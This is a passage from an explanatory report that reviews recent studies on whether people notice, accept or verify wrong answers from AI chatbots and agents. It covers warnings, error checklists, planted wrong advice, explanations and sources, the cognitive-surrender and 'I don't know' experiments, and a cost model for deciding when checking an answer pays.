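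In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that the models had rewritten to express low, medium or high confidence at three different lengths. Both the wording and the length affected how much people believed the answers. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Readers could evidently use expressed confidence as a cue once it was informative, but the models' usual wording had hidden much of that information.

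The confidence that more recent models state in their answers also helps somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. A score of 0.73 means that, for a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the model's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, which is a little worse than Helen's 77%. This would help somebody with no other clues, but in about a quarter of such pairs the model would be more confident in the wrong answer, and wording that accurately reported its confidence would make that answer more convincing.

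### Warnings and lists of errors

If people notice more than they act on, telling them to look for errors might help. Nahar and colleagues tested this in January 2024 with 419 participants. All of them saw the same answers, but 212 also saw a warning modelled on the one ChatGPT carried at the time: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

| | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning | Detected without warning | Detected with warning |
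|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Slightly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Very false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning did not lower participants' ratings of true answers, which it should have done if it had simply made them more suspicious. It therefore seems to have made them better at telling false answers from true ones, perhaps because they read more carefully. The "unsure" option prevents an exact calculation of sensitivity and criterion from these figures. Participants may also have already known many of the true answers, in which case the warning would not have made them doubt those answers. The researchers did not ask what participants knew, because the question itself might have made them more wary.

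The warning had a small effect. Participants who saw it still failed to reject about two-thirds of the slightly false answers. They also "liked" and shared false answers as much as those who saw no warning, although they clicked "dislike" more often. The median session lasted about 16 minutes, so the experiment could not show whether people keep noticing a warning that appears under every answer for months.

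A general warning does not specify what to look for. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tried more specific help with ten scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each with at least ten years of research experience. The participants chose three papers of their own and wrote twelve questions about them. Mixtral 8x7B, an older LLM small enough to run on the researchers' own machines, then answered the questions using the text of the papers. The participants first commented aloud on the answers as they read them, then reviewed the answers again using a list of questions based on types of error that the researchers had identified in earlier work.

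Without the list, all ten scientists noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed wrong details. Going through the list helped little with these errors, but it helped a lot with made-up citation details, such as false author names, journals or page numbers. Only one scientist noticed any of these unprompted, because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong. With the list, eight found them according to the paper's table, though its text names only five.

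These people were very well placed to judge, since they had written the papers. But they concentrated on whether the science was right and paid little attention to the references, which they could easily have recognised as false. Prior knowledge helps with the parts of an answer that a person thinks to check. The traveller may know that advance tickets have special rules but not think of this while reading a general answer about refunds.

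Part of the improvement may have come from reading the answers twice, since the study had no group that reread them without the list. Its counts show how many scientists reported each type of error, but not what share of the errors they found or how often they objected to something correct. The list might therefore have made them more willing to call something an error, as well as directing their attention. This matters less for invented references, because authors can usually say for certain whether a citation to their own paper is right.

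A list of error types also cannot help people notice a type it leaves out, and some errors are hard to see even when a specialist is looking for them. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received an account of their properties and uses. The scientist remarked that "none of it's wrong", but the account did not answer the question. Only one of the ten scientists reported an error of this type without the list, and two reported one with it.

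### Silent defects and visible failures

People who use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks rather than just answering questions, have to judge finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. The participants ranged from beginners to advanced Python users. To judge the code, they could read and edit it, run it with their own examples, and ask the agent questions.

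The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, an error that the study's automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

Participants easily recognised the visible failures, but of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they fixed 28 (39%) and recognised four more but failed to fix them. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

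In 65 of the 71 cases, they tried to evaluate the code by doing something beyond the compulsory checks. But in 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In five more, they looked into a reasonable risk unrelated to the defect. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

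One task shows why effort alone was not enough. The agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but would not have revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero, but a person needed some idea of what might be wrong to think of that test.

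Programming knowledge helped here too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so the figures do not show that people would catch more errors by taking longer.

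How thorough people felt they had been was a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than how confident they were. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one said the opposite. But people who rated themselves as thorough in general did not check more than those who rated themselves lower.

There was no sign that seeing a visible failure made participants more careful in a lasting way. Across all the tasks, they fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. It doesn't establish that a single success cancels the effect of a failure, because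 the second figure comes from just six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with the share of defects fixed ranging from 8% to 75% by task.

Participants improved from 28% to 51% in the second half of the session, but their confidence hardly changed. By then the researchers had shown them the results of their first three tasks, and some participants said this had made them check more carefully. Practice may also have helped.

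### Judging with an AI's help

Another way to help people spot errors is to give them AI assistance while they judge. Shi and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, studied this on a much larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems, conversations in which an AI might be lying, and plans that might be unsafe. The raters answered the items themselves rather than judging whether an AI's answer was wrong, so the study measures error detection only indirectly.

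Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. Another group worked with Gemini, which split each item into smaller questions and filled in answers where its confidence was high. Three people rated each item under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's.

Assistance made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. The effect was different when the researchers looked separately at the items each model had got right and those it had got wrong.

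| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% right | 20.6% right |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% right | 21.8% right |
| Items Sonnet got right | – | 7.3 points higher |
| Items Gemini got right | – | 11.5 points higher |

Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the items correctly and got about 1,370 wrong. Raters without help answered roughly 500 of these correctly, and raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions answered roughly 280 correctly. On the items Sonnet got right, the assisted raters gave about 190 more correct answers than the unassisted raters. This made up for most of the loss, so the overall score barely changed even though the assisted raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors.

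Shi and colleagues do not attribute these differences to the assistance. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that participants were assigned at random, so the people who worked with Sonnet may have differed from those who worked alone. The "wrong" items are those the model got wrong in a separate run, in which it could search the web for some of the factual questions. Raters saw suggestions from a version without search, so the suggestions did not always contain the same mistake.

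Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if people moved towards the AI's answers without getting better at telling which were right. The results for unsafe plans fit this reading. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with help, depending on the model, while their accuracy on safe plans rose with help. Both changes would occur if raters became more reluctant to call a plan unsafe.

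When Sonnet's first choice was wrong, its suggestions sometimes still included the right answer. Raters who picked one of the suggestions in these cases chose the right one only 11% of the time in the set of conversations about lying, and 16% of the time in a set about which reply a person would prefer. Picking at random would have done better, since there were at most three suggestions. The raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking.

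## Why people accept wrong answers

To find out why people accept wrong answers, researchers plant errors in an AI's advice. They compare people's answers with and without the AI, or after right and wrong advice. In most of these experiments, at least half of the advice is wrong, which is probably far more than people see in everyday use.

### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer tends to come to mind before the right one. In a puzzle of this type, a coat and a scarf cost £110 together, and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf. The scarf costs £5, but the tempting answer is £10.

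Participants with AI access had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. About half of its answers were wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory. The 121 without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

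Other accounts of this work give either 80% or 73% as the rate at which people followed wrong answers. Both figures come from the paper, but they cover different sets of people:

- **79.8%** comes from the first experiment. It is the share of occasions on which a participant opened the chat, received a wrong answer and gave that answer.
- **73.2%** is the same share across all three experiments, which included people working against a clock or for money. In another 19.7% of cases, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

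Both figures exclude puzzles on which participants left the chat closed, which they often did. In the first experiment, they opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

Even 42% overstates the harm, because the planted error was the mistake that many people make unaided. Someone who thought of £10, opened the chat to confirm it and saw £10 counts as following the chatbot. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, relative to the comparison group. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles where they opened it, a drop of about 27 points on those puzzles. So people followed about 80 of every hundred wrong answers they saw, but they would probably have got only about 27 of those puzzles right without the chatbot.

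Across right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot solved an average of about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 65% to 77%.

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of the work to a tool but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. In their theory, AI is a third system of thought alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. They don't consider surrender inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

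The term describes a mental process, but the experiments recorded only people's answers. Shaw and Nave count each wrong answer that a person followed as surrender, and each one that a person rejected and corrected as offloading. This rule counts people as surrendering even if they worked through the coat puzzle, made the usual mistake and then got the same answer from the chatbot. It also leaves out anyone who copied seven right answers without reading the explanations. The 73.2% is a sound measure of over-reliance among people who consulted the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they had stopped thinking.

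### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments testing whether people still admit they don't know an answer when an AI offers them one. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

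The researchers asked about details that people rarely describe online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model the questions directly. In the other four, they saw one of three wrong answers that the researchers had recorded earlier. The advice appeared automatically in the last experiment, but participants had to ask for it in the others. Each experiment also had a comparison group without AI.

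In three of the experiments, the researchers also offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live advice on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded advice on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
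| The same, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| The same, with payment reminders instead of ratings | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among unpaid participants in the last three experiments, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with AI 9.2%. The AI therefore replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as filling gaps with errors. Yet average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was higher with AI (75.9) than without it (29.6). When the researchers paid for accuracy, the averages were 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it.

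Payment made people less dependent on the AI. They asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. They also got more answers right. In the two experiments that reminded participants of the payment before each question, "I don't know" answers became slightly more common, but they were still far rarer with AI than without it.

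Participants lost money by accepting wrong answers. Saying "I don't know" lost them nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the first experiment with reminders, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing about 6 cents per question on average. Those without AI lost about half a cent.

### Assistants that keep being wrong

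Participants in the film experiments never found out how bad the advice was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people do find out. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an LLM, and answered those five again.

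The researchers told the LLM which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The researchers gave some participants feedback by telling them the right answer after each conversation.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

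| | Adopted the wrong answer after four right ones | Adopted the wrong answer after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received no feedback were no less likely to believe an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Those who received feedback relied far less on the assistant that had been wrong.

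The students in the 67% all gave up a right answer for a wrong one. They had correctly learned from the feedback that the assistant was reliable, which made them more likely to accept its first mistake. Feedback of this kind changes how readily people accept answers in general, but it doesn't help them see that a particular answer is wrong.

The first two experiments used the question each student was least sure about. With feedback, 95% of students accepted the answer of an assistant that had always been right, 80% accepted that of one that had been right half the time, and 61% accepted that of one that had never been right. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. The assistant argued for the right answer in about half of the cases, so these figures do not measure over-reliance alone. Students were no more likely to accept its answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

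Students without feedback resisted some errors in the earlier conversations of the second experiment. When the assistant disagreed with them, 53% accepted its answer if it was always wrong, compared with 83% if it was always right. Yet this didn't make them warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

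### Explanations, sources and tone

The form of an answer also affects whether people accept it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links to real sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

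The last two columns of the table show how often participants would be right overall if Theta were wrong half the time, as in the experiment, or one time in ten. The last column assumes that people would respond to each kind of answer as they did in the experiment.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy, half wrong | Overall accuracy, one in ten wrong |
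|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what participants already believed. The researchers didn't record participants' answers before showing them Theta's, so the agreement rates combine reliance on Theta with mistakes participants already shared with it. But they shuffled the kinds of answer across questions, so the differences between the rows still show the effects of explanations and sources.

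Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When an answer was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it had no explanation, but only 28% of the time if it had one.

Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. When a wrong answer came with sources, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The sources were genuine and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages.

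The best form of answer depends on how often the AI is wrong. When half the answers were wrong, sources alone gave the highest accuracy. On these figures, adding an explanation improves accuracy once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, because it then leads people to accept more additional right answers than additional wrong ones.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong explanations. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

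A friendlier tone can have a similar effect to an explanation. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who saw a more conversational version trusted it more. The researchers think this is because conversation suppresses the "negative machine heuristic", people's assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of human judgement.

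The researchers also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could press a button to check the information, some had to press it before continuing, and some had none of these. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State University, reports that the icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button trusted the assistant less, and nearly half clicked when they had the choice. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start. The study also measured how credible people found the assistant, not what they would do about a real illness.

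### Too little knowledge to resist

The simplest explanation for why people accept wrong answers is that they don't know enough to question them. If so, people who know more should resist better, and to some extent they do. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their first answer. According to a model fitted to the pooled results, an LLM would talk 82% of people out of a right answer they held with 50% confidence, and 60% out of one they held with 90% confidence.

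That 60% is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems. These people apparently knew the answer and dropped it, but confidence is a poor guide to knowledge in these experiments. Participants got about half of the original questions right, no better than guessing between two options, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A student who was 95% sure of a right answer may have had little to back it up once the LLM argued fluently against it.

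The same doubt applies to the right answers that disappeared in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses because the marking was generous. When asked what vehicle a character drives, someone who answered "a car" was marked right, while someone who copied the AI's more precise "Fiat 500" was wrong.

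People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave better first answers but were no less likely to be persuaded. Lack of knowledge probably explains much of why people accept wrong answers, but these experiments measured knowledge only through confidence and self-ratings. A better experiment would first test what each participant knew and could give reasons for.

### Saving effort

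Another possibility is that people could spot more errors but don't take the trouble. Incentives should then help, and in the third experiment by Shaw and Nave they seemed to. Some of its 450 online participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Participants who opened the chat responded as follows:

| | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
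|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

With payment and feedback, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and their sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. General suspicion would have made them reject more of both. The chatbot was right or wrong at random on each puzzle, so people could not have learned from its record which answers to doubt. They seem to have worked out more of the puzzles themselves. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, people with payment and feedback were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the others.

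This shows that effort matters when people have the means to find the answer. Participants received both the money and the feedback or neither, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. The film experiments varied payment alone and found a smaller benefit. That makes sense, because people can solve a puzzle by thinking harder, but they can't recall the colour of a uniform they never noticed.

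Personality results also suggest that effort matters. People with a higher need for cognition, the inclination to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking, resisted wrong answers more in both Shaw and Nave's pooled results and those of Jones and colleagues. In the puzzle experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test also followed fewer wrong answers, but that could reflect ability as much as effort.

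However, laziness doesn't explain the results of the film experiments well. The easiest way through the questionnaire was to leave every question blank, but people asked for the AI's advice on about five out of six questions and then typed in an answer. A 30-second limit on each puzzle also didn't make people follow wrong advice more often. They followed it 72% of the time with the limit and 75% of the time without it, although with the limit, fewer of those who rejected the advice found the right answer.

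### Reasonable deference

People may also follow wrong answers because the AI tools they know are usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules this out because the AI in their experiments was nearly always wrong, so people who followed it were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

That argument would work only if participants had known how bad the AI was, but they didn't know the model's name and received no feedback. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the rest. Someone used to chatbots like these could reasonably expect a right answer. Under Fok and Weld's distinction, participants' reliance was a failure judged by its outcome but may have been a sensible strategy.

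Deference also explains why people almost stopped answering "I don't know". Someone who has just read an answer from a source they consider reliable no longer thinks they lack the answer, and they should also feel more confident. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as often when the advice is usually right. If they do, the change would mostly be beneficial.

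Changes in trust over time also fit this explanation. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 83% of people who initially disagreed with an LLM switched to its answer in the first conversation. By the fifth conversation, after feedback, the figure was 90% for an LLM that had always been right and 55% for one that had been right half the time. People seem to start with high expectations and lower them when they learn of errors. Without feedback, they have less reason to lower them.

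People asked the AI for less advice when they stood to lose money, which is hard to explain by deference alone. Anyone who thought the AI was their best source should have asked it at least as often when money was at stake. The possible loss may have reminded people that the AI could be wrong, or made them more willing to rely on their own memory.

Among students who were unsure, 61% adopted an assistant's answer after feedback had shown it to be wrong four times out of four. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, which leaves an excess of about 20 percentage points. On a question with two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can choose the other answer. Four errors may be too few to justify doing that, but they are a poor reason to accept the assistant's fifth argument. These students also thought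 poorly of the assistant, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

In the puzzle experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. This doesn't show whether deference or low effort was the reason, because some people may trust AI because it has served them well, and others because trusting it saves them the work of thinking.

### Trust in the experimenter

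Finally, participants may trust the researchers who supply the AI. They might naturally assume that a university would not give them a useless tool, especially when the advice appears beside the question without their asking for it.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that people were not mainly trusting the researchers. If they had been, they should have followed any advice they saw in the experiment. But in the third experiment, conversations changed 42% of answers and bare hints only 17%, though both came from the same researchers. In the fourth, human advisors using the same chat window persuaded 50% of the people who disagreed with them in the first conversation, compared with 83% for the LLM. The students in the earlier experiments had also read that the study involved some deception and that the advisor might not always be correct.

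Trust in the researchers therefore can't explain why a conversation with an LLM is more persuasive, but it could explain part of the response to the bare hints. When students received these hints without feedback, 16% to 19% gave up an answer they were almost certain of, compared with about 3% expected by chance. The researchers supplied the AI in all five sets of experiments, and none compared it with a chatbot that participants had chosen themselves.

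## When and how people check an answer

Verification means comparing an answer with something outside it, such as a source, a second tool or a person. Rereading the answer does not count, because it adds no new information. Verification stops an error only if the person decides to check and chooses a method that would expose that error. In the refund example, 75 of the 100 travellers did not check, and five of the 25 who did found something that misled them. Most studies record whether and how people check, but fewer establish whether the check would have worked.

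### When a check is worth the trouble

Checking takes time, and many answers are right, so checking everything would be wasteful. A check pays when

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check exposes the error, L is the loss if nobody notices it, and C is the cost of checking. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of error at which a check pays:

threshold = C ÷ (d × L)

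*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the example of a short brief containing nine company figures. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, and a wrong figure that reaches the client leads to ten hours, or 600 minutes, of lost time. If the check always finds the error, checking saves time on average when the chance that the brief contains an error is above 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%. If the check finds only half the errors, this threshold doubles to 27 ÷ (0.5 × 600) = 9%.

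Lijo set these figures for an experiment on an AI reviewer, so the results are not evidence about people, but they illustrate how d can rise with effort. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line of the companies' accounts, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. If each lookup takes three minutes, a single lookup is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 3 ÷ (0.32 × 600), or about 1.6%. A quick, partial check can therefore be worthwhile when a thorough one is not.

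Suppose the traveller values five minutes on the operator's website at £1, the ticket costs £60, and the check works 80% of the time, as it did for the hundred travellers. The threshold for checking is then about a 2% chance that the answer is wrong. For a £6 ticket it is about 21%, so someone who doesn't check may be acting sensibly even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

Lijo also works out how long to spend on a check. In this fuller model, each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with if missed. The threshold is then 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, and the best checking time in minutes is

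5 × ln(p ÷ 0.0085)

That comes to about 12 minutes if 10% of answers are wrong, and less than one minute if 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of answers still contain an error after the check. A better AI would save this person time without reducing the errors they act on, until it was so reliable that checking was pointless. Someone who believes that 1% of answers are wrong when the true figure is 10% saves about 12 minutes of checking per answer but loses about 33 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted.

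### What users cannot know

Users rarely have the numbers these formulas require. Lijo points out that people have to estimate the chance of error by checking answers. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%, a person must check about 67 answers and find no errors. For an error rate below 0.85%, the number rises to 352. The answers must all be to the same kind of question, and a non-expert would need the correct answer to each question for comparison. The person may also have to start over when the company updates the model.

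The chance that a check works depends on what is wrong with the answer, which the user doesn't know. The loss from an error depends on later events, such as whether the traveller's meeting moves, and it may fall on someone else, like the client who receives the brief. Of the four quantities, users can judge only the effort of checking fairly well, and they feel it immediately. This probably makes people check less than they should when an error would cause them a large loss later.

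### What prompts people to check

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for tasks they had already planned. Each participant worked for about half an hour while thinking aloud and did not know the study was about checking answers. They were closer to non-expert users than their profession suggests, since eleven were PhD students and ten had worked on their topic for a year or less.

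The study identifies seven factors that affected whether they checked:

- The type of task. People searching for literature examined the sources closely, while those summarising an unfamiliar paper often accepted the summary.
- The importance they attached to checking. Six put it off until they needed the information for their own work.
- The balance of cost and benefit. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass, including one who saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model but decided that it "kind of doesn't matter".
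- How accurate the answer seemed, judging by prior knowledge, references, wording and structure.
- Trust in the chatbot, which came largely from earlier experiences with it.
- An "illusion of relevance", which arose when a reply opened by paraphrasing the question or listed sources with suitable titles.
- The consistency of the conversation. When replies did not fit together, some people went back through the chat to find out whether they or the chatbot had caused the problem.

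Several of these factors could either raise or lower suspicion. Prior knowledge made some participants suspicious, but familiar names and concepts reassured others. One participant took an unfamiliar term as a good sign: "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful." Another checked a quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the source, accepted it as correct and left three other quotations unchecked.

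Nine of the 16 participants said outright that they didn't trust LLMs but used them anyway. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people who postpone checking an answer may never do it. The study probably missed many unchecked answers, because people thinking aloud seldom mention what they accept without question.

Interviews with more ordinary users suggest that they check answers mainly when an answer contradicts what they expected or when a mistake would have serious consequences. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation conducted the interviews for *Where Information Comes From*, speaking with people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. Some, for instance, confirmed answers about legal rights with government sources or law firms. The interviews don't show how common these habits are.

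High stakes are a sensible reason to check an answer, because the more harm an error could do, the less likely it has to be for checking to be worthwhile. The user also doesn't have to notice anything wrong with the answer first. Conflict with expectations is a less reliable trigger, since it exposes errors only where the user's expectations are more accurate than the AI's answer, and it misses mistakes that the two share. Several people in the CNTI interviews caught outdated answers, such as last season's football schedule, but they already knew the subject well.

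### How people check, and where it goes wrong

Zheng, Wu and Fan, in the *Journal of Documentation*, asked 22 people to describe specific times they had checked an AI's output, and collected 44 cases. People checked the information itself, whether it matched the cited source, whether the link worked, or the reasoning the AI displayed. They did this by questioning the AI further, following its links, searching online, asking another AI, asking a person, trying the answer out, or searching archives.

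Trying the answer out works well for a spreadsheet formula, but a traveller who cancels a booking to test an answer about refunds will lose the fare if the answer is wrong. After checking, the people in the study also revised their view of the AI, so a check can affect how they treat later answers. The study deliberately collected only cases in which people checked, so it cannot show how often people check.

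Visani Scozzi and colleagues were able to watch some of these methods go wrong.

| What participants did | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot for sources | One asked three times and got invented references, along with the same two partly relevant links |
| Checked that a source existed | Some links led to missing pages or the wrong page |
| Checked whether a source was reputable | The reply gave too little information, so they had to look elsewhere |
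| Looked for a claim in the source | A text search found nothing if the chatbot had reworded the passage |
| Asked a more specific question | Copilot could not clear up a term it had used, so the participant turned to a familiar paper |
| Compared the reply with the question | The opening matched the question, so the mismatch emerged only after further reading |

Some of these failures still revealed an error. A person who can't find a reference in Google Scholar, for example, has good reason to think the chatbot invented it. In a more worrying case, a participant using ConsensusGPT, a version of ChatGPT that searches academic papers, opened a link to the Consensus website, which wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review. The participant believed the label and discarded the paper, so the check itself introduced the error.

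Checking a source's reputation is different from checking a claim. One participant rejected a paper because the journal did not seem highly ranked, without checking whether the paper was right.

*When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) compared how people check a chatbot with how they check search results. Researchers at the Technion in Israel gave 30 adults aged 18 to 39 two everyday questions about science, health or food. The first was whether a friend should buy an expensive juice detox. For the second, participants chose another topic, such as disposable utensils or Ritalin for children. They researched each question with both Google and Bing Chat, which cited its sources.

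All 30 participants consulted at least three sources when using Google. With Bing Chat, half opened the links it provided, mainly to check whether it had summarised them accurately. The researchers call this "representation evaluation". It can show that the chatbot misreported a page, but not that the page itself is wrong, outdated or about something else, because the chatbot chose the page.

People also looked for information that supported what they already believed, and 16 of the 30 participants did so on both platforms. One participant, who thought people should use only reusable utensils, asked Bing Chat for the disadvantages of bamboo utensils. A search like that may give a one-sided picture even if all the information it returns is accurate.

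The study took place in summer 2023, when most participants had little experience with chatbots, so habits may have changed since. Participants also knew researchers were watching, which probably made them more thorough than usual.

### Searching the web alongside a chatbot

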